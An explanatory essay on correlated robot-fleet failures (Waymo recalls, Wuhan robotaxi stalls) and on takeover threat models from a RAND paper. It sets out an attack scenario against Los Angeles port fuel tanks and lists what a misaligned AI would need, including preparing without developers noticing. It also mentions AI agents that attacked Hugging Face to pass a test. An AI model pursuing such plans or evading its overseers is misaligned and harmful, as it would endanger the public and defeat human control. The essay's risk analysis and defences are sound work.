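Robots fail together when they share a weakness and something triggers it in many of them at once. In Waymo's 2026 recalls, every car had the weakness, but the cars encountered the trigger separately.

Waymo's spring recall was for a software defect that could make cars on faster roads slow down for standing water but not stop. The regulator estimated that all 3,791 recalled cars had the defect. On 20 April, one of them drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio with nobody inside. Waymo restricted the whole fleet's driving in bad weather the same day, so one car's mistake changed how thousands of cars drove.

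A software correction sent to a whole fleet can also fail across that fleet. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona in which they drove past signs closing a freeway ramp (Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026)). It updated the software, but its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. The company then tightened its limits, but three days later its cars entered closed lanes three times in one day (Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026)). Nobody was hurt. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final fix.

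Most known cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses occurred after the update that was supposed to prevent them, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers (Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025)). It exposed much of Waymo's fleet to the same problem at once and overwhelmed the company's remote assistants. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights on the Saturday of the power cut, but some waited too long for an answer and added to the traffic jams.

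Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. They had worked in smaller power cuts, so the company had some reason to trust them. It has since given the cars information about outages so that they can cross with less hesitation. Smith adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone clearing the jam might have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car separately.

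On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go taxis, roughly a tenth of the company's Wuhan fleet, stopped in the middle of the city's roads. Police blamed a system failure and reported no injuries. ifeng.com's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) puts the number at 80 to 100 and reports that several vehicles rear-ended stopped taxis. One passenger waited nearly two hours on an elevated road, and the car's emergency button didn't bring effective help.

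According to ifeng.com, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered their fallback of stopping where they were. One passenger said customer service told him there was a network fault, which supports this explanation. But Baidu had not published the cause by September, so it remains unconfirmed.

If this account is right, each car did what its designers intended. Stopping is sensible for one car that loses its connection on a quiet street, but 100 cars stopped on busy ring roads become obstacles that other drivers don't expect, and they block the people coming to help. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, requires a driverless car to handle a lost connection itself instead of leaving it to remote staff.

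Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day and resumed it only in August, in a few outlying districts. The government also suspended robotaxi authorisations across China for several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*).

The harm in both cities was small because the robots failed by standing still. No robot fleet is known to have made a dangerous movement everywhere at once. But one faulty update can make many machines fail together. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A similar error in the braking software of a fleet of cars could injure many people before anyone could withdraw it. Companies can reduce this risk by sending each update to a few cars first, but the other cars then wait longer for faults to be fixed.

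### One software update from hostile control

In a September 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer and colleagues consider what could happen if someone caused such a failure on purpose. They warn that a single software update could make millions of robots serve an enemy equipped with AI.

Their reasoning is that anyone who controls a robot's software controls its body, and because many robots share the same software, one flaw could open all of them to an attacker. Today, the attacker would still need people to steer the robots or would have to give them all one simple command. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, would remove this limit because each robot could work out for itself how to carry out its orders.

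In the paper's most detailed example, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks near the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other vehicles block the roads to keep out emergency services, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity.

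The paper names both hostile people and a misaligned AI as possible attackers. They would use the same robots, but they need different things. People who hijack robots need:

- a flaw that many robots share, or access to the system a manufacturer uses to send updates;
- robots that can receive their commands and are physically able to do the damage;
- a way to coordinate the robots;
- enough time before the owners notice and regain control.

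A misaligned AI needs most of these too. It could skip the break-in if manufacturers had already installed it as the robots' planner. But it also needs:

- the ability to plan and run a large operation without human help;
- a goal that the attack would serve, and that it keeps pursuing throughout;
- a way to prepare without its developers noticing;
- enough computing power on board the robots, or a connection that people can't cut.

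There is much better evidence for the scenario with human attackers. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. It let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. This was a research demonstration, not an attack, but Unitree is the world's second-largest maker of humanoids.

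The version with a misaligned AI is conjecture. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are the nearest precedent, but they had no robots and were trying to pass a test. Vermeer and colleagues also acknowledge that experts don't agree on when AGI might arrive.

RAND's proposed defences would work against both. A robot could accept updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, and ignore wireless signals from anyone except its authorised controllers. Manufacturers could leave out any motor, sensor or computing power that the robot doesn't need for its job. Regulators could forbid AGI in the software that controls movement.

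These measures have drawbacks. Waymo was able to restrict its cars within hours of the San Antonio flood because it can reach them remotely, but an attacker would want to use the same channel. Waiting for the next charge would delay such corrections, though probably not by much for taxis that charge often. Removing unnecessary abilities is harder for humanoid makers, whose selling point is that one robot can do many jobs. The paper accepts that robots' benefits outweigh their risks in most settings, and that few restrictions, if any, would have no economic cost.

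### What would limit a robot attack

RAND's "millions" includes cars, drones and household robots. Few of these combine the mobility, dexterity and computing power that RAND considers most dangerous. Humanoids come closest, but makers have shipped only about 50,000 since the start of 2025. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 shipments in 2026 and half a million in 2030. Steady growth between those years would bring the five-year total to about 1.1 million, so even on this optimistic forecast there won't be millions of humanoids before the 2030s.

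Most robots can also do very little. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a hacked Roomba can cause much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Today's humanoids mostly dance, greet visitors or record training data, and the best robot software still often fails at handling objects. Cars are an important exception because they can do serious damage just by driving, and the Wuhan taxis disrupted major roads even while stationary.

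Differences between manufacturers also limit how many robots one flaw can affect, since a flaw in AgiBot's software won't give an attacker access to a Waymo car. Suppose five makers each have a 10% chance of a serious flaw that an attacker can find. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all five are vulnerable at once is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five buy the same planner and the flaw is in it, the chance is 10%.

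The current situation is between these extremes. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, but AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about 55% of the world's humanoids in the third quarter, and the top five makers shipped 85%. Google DeepMind sells its robot planner to any developer, so robots from different makers may increasingly share a model. RAND is particularly concerned about dependence on Chinese suppliers, whose government might be able to order a hostile update without hacking anything.

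Robots need electricity, repairs and communication networks, and people run all of these. Unitree says its G1 robot works for about two hours on one charge. After Baidu suspended its robotaxi service in Wuhan, most of the cars spent the next three months under covers in out-of-the-way car parks. If robots turned against people, the operators of charging stations, power grids and phone networks could cut them off.

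This is a strong argument against a lasting takeover but a much weaker one against a single disaster. An attack on a port could be over in an hour, long before the batteries ran down. Cutting the phone network would also stop people from calling an ambulance, and might stop the owners from sending the robots a shutdown command. Robots that carry their own instructions would continue until they ran out of power.

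### Dependence and robot-run factories

These checks could weaken if people came to rely on robots for the work that keeps robots running. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally about AI that governments and companies take people's interests into account partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. On this argument, people gradually lose that influence as machines replace them, even if no AI seizes power.

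Perlo and colleagues apply similar reasoning to robots. They expect employers to rely less on workers and so respond less to their needs, while customers come to depend on the owners of robots for goods and services. They think this could concentrate enough power to help someone carry out a coup. Vermeer and colleagues mention that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, there might not be enough trained people to restore power and fuel supplies after an attack.

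*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that once AI can do all the thinking involved in production, robots and the factories that make them could copy themselves about once a year using today's physical technology. People would then no longer be needed to make spare parts, do repairs or build power stations, so they could not stop the robots by refusing to do this work.

The forecast depends heavily on robots doing every job in a long supply chain, from mining to testing circuit boards. Otherwise, people would still control some essential step. Even then, a population of 1.1 million robots that doubled every year would take about ten years to reach a billion.

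Humanoid shipments are growing faster than that, and Counterpoint expects them to roughly triple in 2026. But they are growing from a very small base, and people run the factories that build them, so the growth doesn't show that robots can reproduce themselves. The humanoids AgiBot has placed in electronics and car-parts factories load and unload machines, which is a small part of a factory's work.

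The argument from dependence also combines two different dangers. The coup that Perlo and colleagues worry about would be misuse, because the danger comes from the people who own the robots. The other danger comes from the robots' own decisions. Switching off robots that people depend on does harm, so an owner who discovers a dangerous fault has to weigh that harm against the harm the fault might do.

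Cities can currently do without robotaxis with little disruption. Wuhan managed without more than 1,000 of them for four months because it had ordinary taxis, buses and a metro. Waymo's 51,000 daily rides in California are a tiny share of trips in a state of about 39 million people, and the regulator could bar its cars from freeways without stranding anyone.

A hospital that had replaced most of its night staff with robots would be in a much harder position. If it learned that the robots sometimes dropped patients, switching them off might leave nobody to lift the patients. It could avoid this by keeping enough nurses on duty to get through a night without robots, but would lose part of the saving that made the robots attractive.
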